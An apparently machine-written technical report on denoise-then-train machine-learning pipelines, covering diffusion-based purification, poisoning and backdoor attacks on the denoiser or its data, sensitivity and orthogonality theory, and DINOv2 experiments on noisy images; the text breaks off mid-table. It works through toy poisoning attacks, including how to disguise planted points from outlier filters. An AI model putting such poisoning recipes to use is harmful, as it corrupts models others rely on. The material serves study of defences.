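# Two-stage denoise-then-train pipelines under adversarial attack

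## What a denoise-then-train pipeline is and where it can be attacked

A denoise-then-train pipeline builds a machine-learning system from noisy or untrustworthy data in two stages. First, a denoiser, a model that takes a corrupted example and returns a cleaned version, processes the whole dataset. Then another model, the downstream learner, trains on the cleaned data. The downstream learner may be a classifier, a feature extractor (a network that turns an image into numbers for other programs to use) or a policy that chooses actions. Single-stage training skips the denoiser and trains the learner on the uncleaned data, with or without a method that tolerates bad examples.

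Suppose a hospital has an archive of grainy low-dose scans and wants software that flags tumours. Its engineers train a denoiser on the archive, run every scan through it, and train a classifier on the denoised images and the radiologists' labels. The classifier cannot learn from a faint shadow that the denoiser has removed, and it treats any shadow the denoiser has added as part of the anatomy. Any imperfect denoiser will make some of these errors by accident, and an attacker can try to cause them deliberately.

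### Why people clean first

Clean training data is often unavailable. *Ditch the Denoiser* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from medical imaging, astronomy, remote sensing and finance, where sensor limits, privacy or cost prevent people from getting clean recordings. Radar images from the Sentinel-1 satellites, for example, contain speckle that only a better sensor and better atmospheric conditions would avoid. The denoiser must then also learn without clean examples. Lu and colleagues use Neighbor2Neighbor, which samples two smaller images from a single noisy one and trains a network to predict one from the other. The two images share nearly the same underlying picture but have different noise, so the network can do well only by predicting that picture.

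Other pipelines assume that someone may have tampered with the training set. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) denoise the whole set with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a kind of image generator described below. Their cleaning step does not depend on how the classifier trains afterwards. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also presents cleaning as a preprocessing step that leaves the classifier's training code unchanged. Adversarial training, the best-known single-stage defence, is more invasive. *NADD* (2026) describes it as changing how the classifier learns and making training much longer, because it generates adversarial examples along the way.

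Because the cleaning does not depend on the learner, a team can clean a dataset once and train many models on the result. This saves time when cleaning is slow, as it can be with diffusion models, which may need hundreds of passes per image. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) presents a cleaner that needs a single pass and runs on each small batch of images during training, instead of storing a cleaned set.

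Pipelines differ in whether they keep the denoiser after training. Bhat and colleagues remove it, and the classifier receives ordinary images directly. Lu and colleagues point out that a model trained only on denoised images cannot handle noisy ones, so if new inputs are as noisy as the original training images (as the hospital's would be), the denoiser has to process each of them first.

### Purification and filtering

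Purification rewrites every example to remove unwanted changes, while filtering deletes the examples that look suspicious and leaves the rest unchanged. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses "dataset purification" for removing malicious samples, which this report calls filtering. "Sanitization" also has two meanings. Hong and colleagues use it for denoising, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), uses it for removing poisoned samples.

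Filtering and purification fail in different ways. Any poisoned example that a filter misses goes into training intact, and any good example it wrongly removes is lost, which Branch and colleagues count against filtering because it shrinks the dataset. Purification treats every image alike, so it doesn't have to separate good examples from bad, but it also alters the clean images, which are the great majority. It doesn't correct labels either. If an attacker has stuck a small patch on a picture of a bird and relabelled it "airplane", a perfect denoiser leaves a clean picture of a bird still labelled "airplane".

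One mixed variant, from Bhat and colleagues, uses a trained model to score how unnatural each image is, then rewrites only the worst-scoring share and leaves the rest unchanged.

### How a diffusion model cleans an image

Many of the denoisers in this field are diffusion models. To train one, developers take a clean image and mix it with Gaussian noise, random values drawn from a bell curve separately for each pixel:

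noisy image = √α × clean image + √(1 − α) × noise

The number α depends on the step number. At step zero, α is 1 and the image is unchanged. α falls with each step, and by the last step the image is almost entirely noise. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and learns to estimate the clean image. In practice, most networks estimate the noise, from which the clean image can be calculated. To generate a new image, a user runs the reverse process, starting from pure noise and applying the network repeatedly to move back one step at a time.

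Cleaning uses the same machinery but starts partway. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, set out the recipe:

1. Choose a step, usually an early one.
2. Add to the suspicious image the amount of noise that belongs to that step.
3. Run the reverse process from there back to step zero.

The chosen step sets the noise level, sigma (σ), the standard deviation of the noise relative to the image. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) gives the conversion as σ² = (1 − α)/α, so a noise level of 0.5 corresponds to the step at which α is 0.8.

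This noise tends to mask small alterations. Attackers commonly change each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels so that people won't notice. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, that limit is about 0.06, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is about eight times as large. Nie and colleagues prove more generally that the distributions of altered and clean images grow steadily more alike as the noise increases.

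Noise can swamp an alteration in every single pixel without erasing it. Its effect adds up over thousands of pixels, so someone who knew the pattern could in principle still detect it. Removing the alteration therefore depends largely on the reverse process, which redraws the image from what the network learned about clean images, ideally without having learned the attacker's pattern.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that a purified image ends up farther from the clean original than the altered image was. They attribute the protection to randomness and compression. The randomness of the procedure makes it harder for an attacker to work out which change to the input would do damage. Compression means that, with the random numbers held fixed, the diffusion model maps neighbouring images to nearly the same output. An altered scan and its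 unaltered version therefore come out almost alike, even if neither output matches the original very well. Liu and Wei studied inputs to classifiers that were already trained, but compression should matter for training data as well. It acts mainly on changes that make an image look unnatural, so changes that could pass for natural variation largely survive.

Purification removes real detail along with the adversarial alterations because noising does not distinguish between small local structures such as a hairline fracture and a faint adversarial pattern. Nie and colleagues derive an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one, which grows as more noise is added. Too little noise leaves the alteration in place, while too much destroys the features that identify the object, and the reverse process then produces a plausible picture of something else. Bhat and colleagues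 tune the amount of noise by looking for the point at which a purified image is closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. They also train their diffusion model on only the early, lightly noised part of the usual schedule, which improves restoration but reduces the model's ability to generate images.

The number of reverse steps matters too. Carlini and colleagues use the network once and take its first estimate of the clean image. They reason that the network already has all the available information about the original at that point, and that each further step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of it. Repeated steps give sharper images, but partly because the denoiser invents detail to replace what the noise removed, which means it does part of the classifier's job. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) adds that diffusion models push unfamiliar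 images towards the closest examples in their training data. For the hospital, that would put a rare lesion at more risk of being altered than a common one.

### Four places to attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by whether the attacker controls the training data, the labels, the model itself, or the inputs at test time. A pipeline with two models has two sets of training data and two sets of weights, and four of the places where it can be attacked involve the denoiser.

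An attacker can tamper with the data before it is cleaned. This requires control over some of the downstream learner's training examples, often 1% or less, which anyone whose uploads end up in a scraped dataset may have. A poison is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change the trained model. It is a clean-label poison if its label is correct and its alteration is hard to see, so a person checking the dataset is likely to miss it. Some poisons make the trained model misclassify one particular image, which the attacker never alters. Others plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input carries a chosen mark, the trigger. Using a backdoor planted with poison requires more access, because the attacker must control some training data and later also put the trigger on an input. In a two-stage pipeline, either kind of poison must still work after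 the denoiser has redrawn it.

The denoiser's training data are a separate target. An attacker must control part of these data to change how the denoiser redraws other images. How hard that is depends on where the builders got them. Branch and colleagues train their denoiser on the same poisoned set that it will later clean, relying on the clean majority to outweigh the poison. When one dataset serves both purposes, each poisoned image is both an input to be cleaned and a training example of what clean images look like. *PureGen* can use public datasets that differ from the one to be cleaned. *ECLIPSE* (2024) uses a very small clean set, which it copies many times to get enough training material.

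To tamper with the denoiser's weights, the numbers set by training, an attacker needs control of the model file but no access to the victim's data. *Watch the Watcher!* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is possible because people download trained diffusion models, since training one standard model on pictures of bedrooms takes over two weeks on eight data-centre graphics processors. In the paper's scenario, the attacker publishes a denoiser with a backdoor, and the victim checks that it performs as advertised and puts it in front of a classifier the attacker knows nothing about. The paper also considers a victim who downloads a clean model and then fine-tunes it (trains it further) on internet data, some of it poisoned. This also corrupts the weights, but the attacker does it by controlling data, so the case belongs with attacks on the denoiser's training data.

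When the denoiser stays in use after training, an attacker can also target the inputs to the finished system. This requires control only of the submitted input, not of the training data or weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, write such a system as f(g(x)), where the denoiser g cleans the input x and the classifier f labels the result. The attacker looks for a small change to x that makes the whole chain answer wrongly. Wang and colleagues argue that keeping g secret is weak protection because an attacker can prepare the change using a public denoiser and then submit the altered input to the system with the private one.

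### What an attack has to beat, and how researchers score it

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to get through. A poison made for an undefended classifier shows little about a pipeline's robustness, because its maker never tried to get it past a denoiser. Vassilev and colleagues describe many defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, so for every result on these pipelines, it matters whether the attacker knew about the cleaning step.

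Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. What counts as an attempt depends on the attack. For a backdoor, researchers put the trigger on many test images and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's class. For a poison aimed at one image, each attempt is a whole training run, so the percentage may be based on only 50 or 100 runs, as in the tests by Bhat and colleagues. For attacks on a finished system, Wang and colleagues separate targeted attacks, which succeed only if the system gives one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. An untargeted count can overstate the attack's success because the system would have misclassified some of the images anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore score only images that every system under comparison classified correctly before the attack.

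Clean accuracy is accuracy on test examples that nobody has tampered with. It must be reported with the attack success rate, because a denoiser that heavily blurred every scan would defeat most triggers but leave the classifier useless. High clean accuracy alone is poor evidence of safety, because a competent attacker takes care to preserve it. It can also be high despite faults that no attacker caused. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* describes a mismatch between denoiser and classifier that causes harm when test images differ slightly from the training data, and that clean accuracy alone does not reveal.

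## How an error in the first stage reaches the trained model

Calculus gives the change in the trained model that results from a small cleaning error. A large error can affect the model quite differently, and an attacker is free to cause one.

Some notation helps. Write φ (phi) for the denoiser's parameters, D_φ(x) for the cleaned version of an example x, and θ (theta) for the downstream learner's parameters. Training picks the θ with the smallest total loss on the cleaned examples:

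θ(φ) = the θ that minimises L(θ, φ) = Σᵢ ℓ(θ; D_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, which grows as the prediction gets further from the label yᵢ. The notation θ(φ) means that the trained model depends on the denoiser.

### The sensitivity formula

At the minimum, the slope of the total loss with respect to θ is zero. A small change dφ in the denoiser changes the cleaned examples, and the slope at the old θ is then no longer zero. Retraining moves θ by whatever amount dθ brings it back:

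H dθ + M dφ = 0, and so dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹M

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L in θ, which measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. M is the mixed second derivative of L, once in θ and once in φ, which measures how much a change in the denoiser changes the gradient used to train the learner. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) uses the same argument, based on the implicit function theorem, to calculate how trained weights respond to poisoned training points. The argument requires that H is invertible and that training has reached the minimum.

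The sensitivity can be large for two reasons. M is large if the denoiser's changes affect features the learner relies on. In the hospital's case, a slight change in how the denoiser treats faint shadows matters much more to a tumour classifier than an equal change to the black border of the scan. H⁻¹ is large if the data barely constrain some combination of the learner's parameters. The loss is then almost flat in that direction, so a small change in its gradient moves θ a long way.

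For deep networks, the formula is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting numbers. Scarvelis and Solomon (2025) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* that such calculations assume a strictly convex loss, one with a single bowl-shaped minimum, and neural network losses aren't strictly convex.

### Why shared errors do not average out

M is a sum over the training examples, so it matters a lot whether their errors point the same way. For example, if a learner simply averages the cleaned values of 100 examples, an error of 1 in a single example moves the average by 0.01. Independent errors of typical size 1 in all 100 examples mostly cancel and move the average by about 0.1. With 10,000 examples, they would move it by only about 0.01.

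If the error is instead in φ, and the denoiser adds 1 to everything it cleans, the average moves by 1 whether there are 100 examples or 10 million. (In the formula, H is the number of examples n and M is −n, so dθ/dφ is 1.) A real denoiser won't shift every image by the same amount, but it applies the same rule to all of them. If the hospital's denoiser smooths away faint shadows, it does so in every scan, and collecting more scans doesn't correct the error.

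How widely a poison affects the denoiser's behaviour depends on the noise level. Scarvelis and Solomon derive how an ideal diffusion model changes when a small share η of its training distribution is replaced by something else, such as poison. They state the result for the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Rewritten for the cleaned image, it is

change in D(z) ≈ η × [p_poison(z) / p_clean(z)] × [D_poison(z) − D_clean(z)]

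where z is a noisy image, each p is the probability density of noisy images from that source, and D_poison and D_clean are the denoisers one would get by training on either source alone. At low noise the two densities hardly overlap, so the change is concentrated on images that resemble the poison. More noise blurs the densities into each other, and the same poison then also affects how the denoiser redraws ordinary images.

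### Two attacks on a very small pipeline

A pipeline small enough to work out by hand shows how shared errors can affect the trained model. It has 100 clean training points with two uncorrelated features, both with mean zero. One feature is useful and has variance 4, and the other is useless and has variance 1. The label equals the useful feature.

The denoiser is a minimal version of principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the data vary most, keeps each point's position along that direction, and discards the rest. The downstream learner is least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Single-stage training runs least squares on both raw features.

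On clean data, the sum of squares is 100 × 4 = 400 for the useful feature and 100 × 1 = 100 for the useless one. The denoiser therefore keeps the useful feature, and least squares gives it a weight of 1. The test error (mean squared error on fresh clean points) is 0. Single-stage training also has a test error of 0, with a weight of 1 on the useful feature and 0 on the useless one.

Attack A adds two points, (0, 13) and (0, −13), both with label 0. The useless feature's sum of squares rises to 100 + 169 + 169 = 438, while the useful feature's stays at 400. The denoiser now keeps the useless feature and discards the useful one in every training point and every later input. The remaining feature has no correlation with the label, so least squares sets its weight to 0 and always predicts 0. Test error rises from 0 to 4, the full variance of the label. The attack does not harm single-stage training,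 because the added points fit the true rule, with both the useful feature and the label equal to 0.

Attack B adds (0, 5) with label 50 and (0, −5) with label −50. The useless feature's sum of squares is now only 150, so the denoiser still discards it. Both planted points become 0 after cleaning, where their false labels have no effect on the weight, and the two-stage pipeline keeps its test error of 0. On the raw data, however, least squares gives the useless feature a weight of

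(5 × 50 + 5 × 50) / 150 = 3.33

and test error is 3.33² × 1 = 11.1.

Neither two-stage nor single-stage training is more robust in general. This denoiser ranks directions by spread without using the labels, so an attacker who can plant extreme feature values can exploit it even when the labels are correct. An attacker who can falsify labels does better against single-stage training, as long as the false labels depend on a feature that the denoiser would have removed.

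Published results show that PCA can protect the regression that follows it and that PCA can itself be attacked. Huang, Hogg and Villar (2020), in *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions*, study an attacker who adds a single training point. When there are more features than points, the attacker can do unlimited damage to plain least squares by giving the data a tiny but non-zero spread in a new direction, which makes H⁻¹ enormous. Running PCA first makes the regression much less vulnerable, because PCA discards directions with so little spread. Li, Lai and Cui (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning*, attack the PCA step itself. They give the attacker a budget for altering the whole data matrix and find the alteration that rotates the kept directions furthest. The effect of this alteration depends on the budget and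 on the gap between the weakest direction PCA keeps and the strongest one it discards.

Attack A overcomes that gap. An attacker who could alter all 100 points, instead of adding new ones, could close it by shrinking the useful feature by a quarter and stretching the useless one by half. This would move the points by a root mean square distance of only about 0.7, and moving them slightly further would make the denoiser switch.

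*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2016) protects the two stages separately. It recovers the true directions with a method designed to withstand poisoned data, then prunes adversarial points during the regression. The small example suggests that neither step would be enough alone, since attack A needs no false labels and attack B never changes the kept direction.

### Making the planted points less conspicuous

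The two points in attack A are easy to spot because they lie 13 standard deviations out on the useless feature. But the denoiser uses only the sum of squares, which an attacker can also raise with many smaller values. Twenty points, ten at (0, 4) and ten at (0, −4), all with label 0, raise the useless feature's total to 100 + 20 × 16 = 420. That exceeds 400, so the denoiser switches and test error is again 4.

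These points are no further from the centre than many clean ones, because 4 is only two standard deviations of the useful feature. A filter that deleted everything more than 5 units from the centre would catch both points of the original attack and none of these twenty. Someone who checked the useless feature by itself would still notice a cluster at four standard deviations. The disguise also requires the attacker to have more access, since the planted points are now a sixth of the training set instead of about 2%.

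Attack B can be spread out too. Twenty points at (0, ±3) with labels of ±6 do not affect the two-stage pipeline, but in single-stage training they give the useless feature a weight of 1.29, which results in a test error of 1.65.

With 100 clean points, attack A succeeds exactly when the number of planted points times their squared distance exceeds 300. This threshold rises in proportion to the number of clean points, so two points planted among a million clean ones would have to sit more than 1,200 units out, which is unrealistically far. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the data doesn't need to place points farther out as the dataset grows, because 20 points at ±4 for every 100 clean ones are enough at any scale.

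### When first-stage errors hardly matter

Attack A takes effect abruptly. When the two planted points are at ±12, the sums of squares are 400 and 388 and the pipeline makes no error, but when they are at ±13 the pipeline is useless.

The sensitivity formula gives no warning of this. Let φ be the angle between the direction the denoiser keeps and the useful feature. If the downstream learner does as well as it can with what it receives, test error is

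4 tan²φ / (4 + tan²φ)

A tilt of 6 degrees adds about 0.011 to the error, and a tilt of 12 degrees adds about 0.045. This is a second-order effect, since the error from a small tilt grows roughly with the square of the angle. At φ = 0, M is zero, so the formula gives a sensitivity of zero. Yet attack A turns the kept direction by 90 degrees, and the error is 4.

In this example M vanishes by luck, because the features are uncorrelated and the label depends on only one of them. Statisticians arrange for it deliberately, and call the property Neyman orthogonality. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, built a general two-stage method on it. Suppose researchers want the effect of a drug's dose on blood pressure from ordinary patient records:

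blood pressure = effect × dose + g(patient's characteristics) + noise

One approach is to estimate g with machine learning, subtract it, and regress what remains on the dose. Any error in the estimate of g then carries over into the estimated effect. The same shared-error problem arises here because sicker patients tend to get higher doses, so the errors are multiplied by a quantity that is not zero on average and don't cancel.

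The remedy is to train another first-stage model that predicts the dose from the patient's characteristics, and to use only the part of the dose it does not predict. The bias then depends on the product of the two models' errors. If each error is 0.1, the product is 0.01.

Foster and Syrgkanis (2019), in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning*, extend the idea to almost any second-stage learner, including neural networks. They require the mixed derivative of the expected loss, the counterpart of M, to be zero at the correct first stage and the best second stage. Given some smoothness, a first-stage error of size ε then adds on the order of ε⁴ to the final loss if the loss is strongly convex in the predictions, and ε² in a broader class of problems that meet a stricter version of the condition. *Orthogonal Machine Learning* (2017) finds conditions under which even less accurate first stages are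 enough. It also proves that no useful higher-order version of the condition exists when the unpredictable part of the treatment (here the dose) is Gaussian.

An ordinary denoise-then-train pipeline is not guaranteed to have this property. Its denoiser learns to restore images, and nothing in that training makes M vanish for the classifier that follows.

### Why orthogonality does not stop an attacker

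Orthogonality protects a pipeline only against small first-stage errors. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) call it a "local robustness property" in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*. Squared first-stage errors still affect the result, so the first stage has to be accurate. A common benchmark is that, for n examples, its error should shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples. Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise assume in practice that the first-stage estimate lies in a "properly shrinking neighborhood" of the truth.

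Ordinary estimation error can meet that assumption, because more data usually improves the estimate. An error introduced by an attacker need not shrink. In the worked example, an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data keeps the denoiser 90 degrees off, however large the dataset is.

The method's other safeguard, fitting the two stages on separate parts of the data, doesn't help much either. It prevents the first stage's overfitting from contaminating the second, but poison can be in both parts. If the worked example's clean data split evenly and one planted point from attack A lands in each half, the sums of squares in each half are 200 and 50 + 169 = 219, so fitting on either half selects the wrong feature.

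Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, tested an orthogonal two-stage estimator on simulated datasets with 1,500 records and a true treatment effect of 0.5. Kim added 15 plausible records, 1% of the total, chosen to lower the estimate, and refitted both stages. The estimate fell by a median of 0.113 when treated and untreated people had similar characteristics, and by 1.761 when they had little in common. The larger fall is more than enough to make a beneficial treatment appear harmful. Random plausible records barely moved the estimate on average, so a test with random errors would have made the estimator look safe.

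A poisoned record can affect such an estimator directly, as one of the records in the final calculation, and indirectly, by changing the first-stage models and so the predictions for the other records. Kim's formula adds the two effects, and the indirect one contains the same kind of inverse Hessian as the sensitivity formula. In tests with one added record, predictions that ignored the indirect effect had a correlation of 0.990 with the true change in the estimate, and including it raised the correlation to 0.999. Most of the change in those tests was therefore direct, so Kim's results are better evidence that orthogonality fails to bound an attack than that attacks work mainly through the first stage. Refitting the first stage can even reduce the damage. In one small example, two planted records would have made the estimate negative with the first stage held fixed, but it took four with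 refitting.

Contamination can also defeat a defence by distorting the cutoff that the defence uses to detect outliers. *SHIFT* (Uehara, 2026) estimates dose-response curves with an orthogonal pipeline whose last step discards outliers. When that step set its cutoff from the raw outcomes, a dense patch of outliers inflated the cutoff and re-entered the fit. With 25% contamination, setting the cutoff from the residuals of a robust fit instead reduced the curve's error from 1.03 to 0.33. The outliers were simulated, not optimised by an attacker, so the remaining error could be larger under attack.

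### What cleaning cannot add

The data-processing inequality sets a limit on any denoiser, attacked or not. Let y be a label, x the noisy image and z the cleaned image. Since the denoiser computes z from x without seeing y,

I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement for accuracy with two classes: the best possible classifier of cleaned images makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier of raw ones. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) puts it as "no benefit in pre-processing the data".

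Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one because they have to learn from limited data, and this is where cleaning can help. Turgeman and Tirer analyse a classifier that estimates the average of each class and assigns a new example to the nearer one. Their cleaning step reduces the number of dimensions without losing the difference between the classes, so the classifier has less irrelevant variation to average away. For one of their settings, in which cleaning cuts 2,000 dimensions to 1,000, their formula gives these error rates:

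| Training examples per class | Raw data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The benefit of denoising shrinks as the training set grows and disappears in the limit. Turgeman and Tirer saw a similar pattern when they trained a standard image classifier on noisy images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Denoising reduced errors most at intermediate training-set sizes.

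Turgeman and Tirer trained their denoiser on 15,000 clean images that the classifier never saw. Such a denoiser can bring in knowledge from outside the noisy dataset, but the inequality still applies once that knowledge is counted. Everything in a cleaned dataset comes from the raw data, the denoiser's training data and random numbers, so cleaning cannot add information about the labels that neither the data nor the denoiser's training contained. Outside data is not the only source of the benefit, since a denoiser they trained without clean images gave similar results. Still, a comparison with single-stage training can mislead if only the pipeline had access to the extra images.

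No later stage can recover information that the denoiser destroys. If the two features in the worked example are independent, attack A reduces the mutual information between the cleaned data and the label to zero. A larger network or a more robust training method in the second stage would then do no better than least squares, and repairing the model would require going back to the raw data.

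## Training on noisy images with and without a denoiser: the DINOv2 experiments

In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu and colleagues test how much cleaning helps by giving a two-stage pipeline and a single-stage learner the same noisy images. The comparison is fair because the denoiser also trains on those images, so the pipeline uses no outside data. The noise is random, and the experiments include no adversarial attacks.

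The downstream learner is DINOv2, a method for training image feature extractors without labels. It makes several views of each image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it, and trains a student network so that its output for one view matches a teacher network's output for another. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student. Lu and colleagues evaluate a trained extractor by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its output.

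Noise is a particular problem for this kind of training. Lu and colleagues add noise to each image once, before training starts, so all views of an image share the same noise. A network can then make its outputs for those views agree by encoding the noise instead of the object. Patil and Wang (2026) describe this shortcut in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*.

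More data does not necessarily cure this. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, analyse linear models in which signal and noise lie in separate directions. Rearranged, their condition for learning from noisy images is

(view variance / noise variance) in every noise direction > (view variance / signal variance) in every signal direction

where view variance is how much the random cropping and recolouring changes the image in that direction. The changes must disturb every kind of noise, relative to its size, more than they disturb any useful feature. If they don't, a model trained on noisy images never converges to the one that clean images would give, even with unlimited data. A linear model trained with labels does converge. The benefit of denoising disappeared with enough data in Turgeman and Tirer's classifier, but it need not do so for a feature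 extractor trained without labels.

### How the denoiser learns without clean images

Neighbor2Neighbor samples its two smaller images, a and b, from neighbouring pixels, and trains the denoiser D to make the average of ‖D(a) − b‖² as small as possible. Write b as s + n, where s is the underlying picture and n is noise. If n averages zero whatever the picture and whatever the noise in a, then

average of ‖D(a) − b‖² = average of ‖D(a) − s‖² + average of ‖n‖²

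The denoiser has no influence over the last term, so it can reduce the loss only by getting closer to s.

The noise in these experiments doesn't quite average zero, because Lu and colleagues clip every noisy pixel to the range from black (0) to white (255). They note that this irreversibly distorts some of the noise. At their strongest setting, sigma is 255, so the standard deviation of the noise equals the whole range. Half of the random draws at a black pixel would make it darker than black, and clipping sets those values back to 0. The other half brighten it, so its average value is about 80. By the same reasoning, a white pixel averages about 175. A denoiser that minimises the loss above learns these averages, so even a perfectly trained one would return pictures with about 37% of the original contrast.

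This fault is the same in every picture the denoiser cleans, and the denoiser has no clean images that would reveal it. Lu and colleagues warn more generally that a two-stage pipeline "risks transferring the denoiser's bias" to the feature extractor.

### The four training schemes

Lu and colleagues compare four ways of using the same noisy images:

- **Two-stage:** DINOv2 trains on denoised images only. The denoiser stays in use afterwards.
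- **Noisy only:** DINOv2 trains on the noisy images, with no denoiser at any point.
- **Curriculum:** DINOv2 trains on denoised images first and then on the noisy originals, with its learning rate and other schedules restarted at the switch. The finished model takes noisy images directly.
- **Curriculum with a frozen teacher:** This adds an extra teacher network during the noisy phase. The teacher is a copy of the model trained on denoised images, and its weights no longer change.

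In the last scheme the training loss is

DINOv2 loss on noisy views + λ × mismatch between the student's output for a noisy view and the frozen teacher's output for the denoised version of the same image

The number λ sets how strongly the frozen teacher constrains the student. Lu and colleagues found that longer training needs a smaller λ. On the smaller dataset at the strongest noise, they used a λ of 1.1 when training for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and 0.2 when training for 1,000.

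### Accuracy on noisy images

The smaller dataset, ImageNet-100, has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes. ImageNet-1k has over a million in 1,000 classes. At sigma 255, where many of the images are unrecognisable to the naked eye, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Training scheme | ImageNet-1k, 100 epochs | ImageNet-100, 200 epochs | ImageNet-100, 500 epochs | ImageNet-100, 1,000 epochs |
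|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 57.2 | 57.0 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| Curriculum with frozen teacher | 55.8 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| Curriculum | 53.5 | 47.9 | 54.7 | 59.0 |
| Noisy only | 51.0 | 35.8 | 52.7 | 56.8 |

The preprint gives two figures for the frozen-teacher scheme on ImageNet-1k, 55.8 in one table and 54.9 in another. A later version of the paper, reprinted by Lu (2026) in *Master's Project Report*, gives 55.8 in both tables. The ranking is the same with either number.

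On ImageNet-100, the two-stage model's lead over the noisy-only model shrinks from 21.2 points at 200 epochs to 3.7 at 1,000. The noisy-only model needs 1,000 epochs to reach about the accuracy the two-stage model has at 200, so much of the denoiser's benefit is faster learning. The lead also shrinks with milder noise, from 13.6 points to 2.8 at sigma 100 and from 6.8 to 1.7 at sigma 50. The noisy-only model was still improving when the longest runs ended, so it is unclear whether the gap would eventually close or whether part of it is permanent, as the theory of Van Assel and colleagues allows.

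DINOv2 also gains more from denoising than other methods do. Lu and colleagues repeated the 200-epoch comparison at sigma 100 with five other methods of training feature extractors without labels, and the two-stage models led by 3.6 to 8.2 points. The two-stage model isn't always the best on noisy images. When the task was to find photographs of the same Oxford landmark at sigma 255, the frozen-teacher model had a mean average precision of 17.1 out of 100, compared with 15.7 for the two-stage model and 7.4 for the noisy-only model.

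Exposure to noise during training matters more here than the amount of training data. Lu tested the official DINOv2 release, which was trained on 142 million images without added noise, on ImageNet-1k at sigma 255. Its accuracy was only 29.0%, even with a linear classifier trained on noisy images. The frozen-teacher model reached 55.8% after training on about a hundredth as many images.

### Accuracy on clean images

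Lu and colleagues also gave the trained models the original, noise-free test photographs. They left out the denoiser, since there was nothing to remove. "Best curriculum" in this table is the better of the two curriculum schemes:

| Dataset and training noise | Two-stage | Best curriculum | Noisy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, sigma 100 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet-1k, sigma 255 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 61.6 |
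| ImageNet-100, sigma 50 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 78.8 |
| ImageNet-100, sigma 100 | 76.0 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| ImageNet-100, sigma 255 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 58.8 |

A curriculum model beats the two-stage model in four of the five settings, and even noisy-only training beats it in two of them. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the denoiser discarding information, which is then unavailable to the second stage. That explanation is consistent with the data-processing inequality, and it would explain why a final phase of training on the noisy originals helps, since those images still contain the detail the denoiser removed.

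Lost information is probably not the whole explanation. The two-stage model scores 56.7% on clean photographs (last row), lower than its 60.5% on denoised versions of noisy ones. A clean photograph contains at least as much information about its subject as a denoised copy, so the model seems to have adapted to its denoiser's style, perhaps including the reduced contrast. If the linear classifier was trained on denoised images, some of the mismatch may be in the classifier rather than the features. The effect does not appear on ImageNet-1k, where the two-stage model does better on clean photographs than on denoised ones at both noise levels.

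This is the closest the experiments come to measuring inherited denoiser bias. They show a model doing worse than the others once the denoiser is gone, but they don't separate the effect of what the denoiser removed from the effect of what it added. For the hospital with the grainy scans, keeping the denoiser gains a point or two if new scans will be as noisy as the old ones, but one of the curriculum models is safer if it buys a better scanner.

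### What the curriculum models inherit from the denoiser

Once the denoiser is no longer used, an attacker can't use it to distort images, though the feature extractor itself remains open to attack. By then, the denoiser has already affected the model's weights. In the 200-epoch curriculum, the first 140 epochs use only denoised images. The frozen-teacher scheme depends on the denoiser for longer, because the teacher learned from denoised images and receives a denoised copy of each training image until the last step. It also requires more training than the student's 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k, because the teacher needs 70 epochs of its own on denoised images.

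The student can't skip the denoised phase. When Lu and colleagues started the student from random weights and relied on the frozen teacher alone, accuracy fell below 20%. A frozen teacher trained separately on the same denoised images helped little at a low λ, and at a high λ it gave worse results than no frozen teacher. The student can follow the teacher only if both come from the same denoised training run.

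The denoiser does not have to be good, however. Lu varied how long it trained and measured the curriculum model's accuracy on ImageNet-100 at sigma 100:

| Denoiser training | Accuracy |
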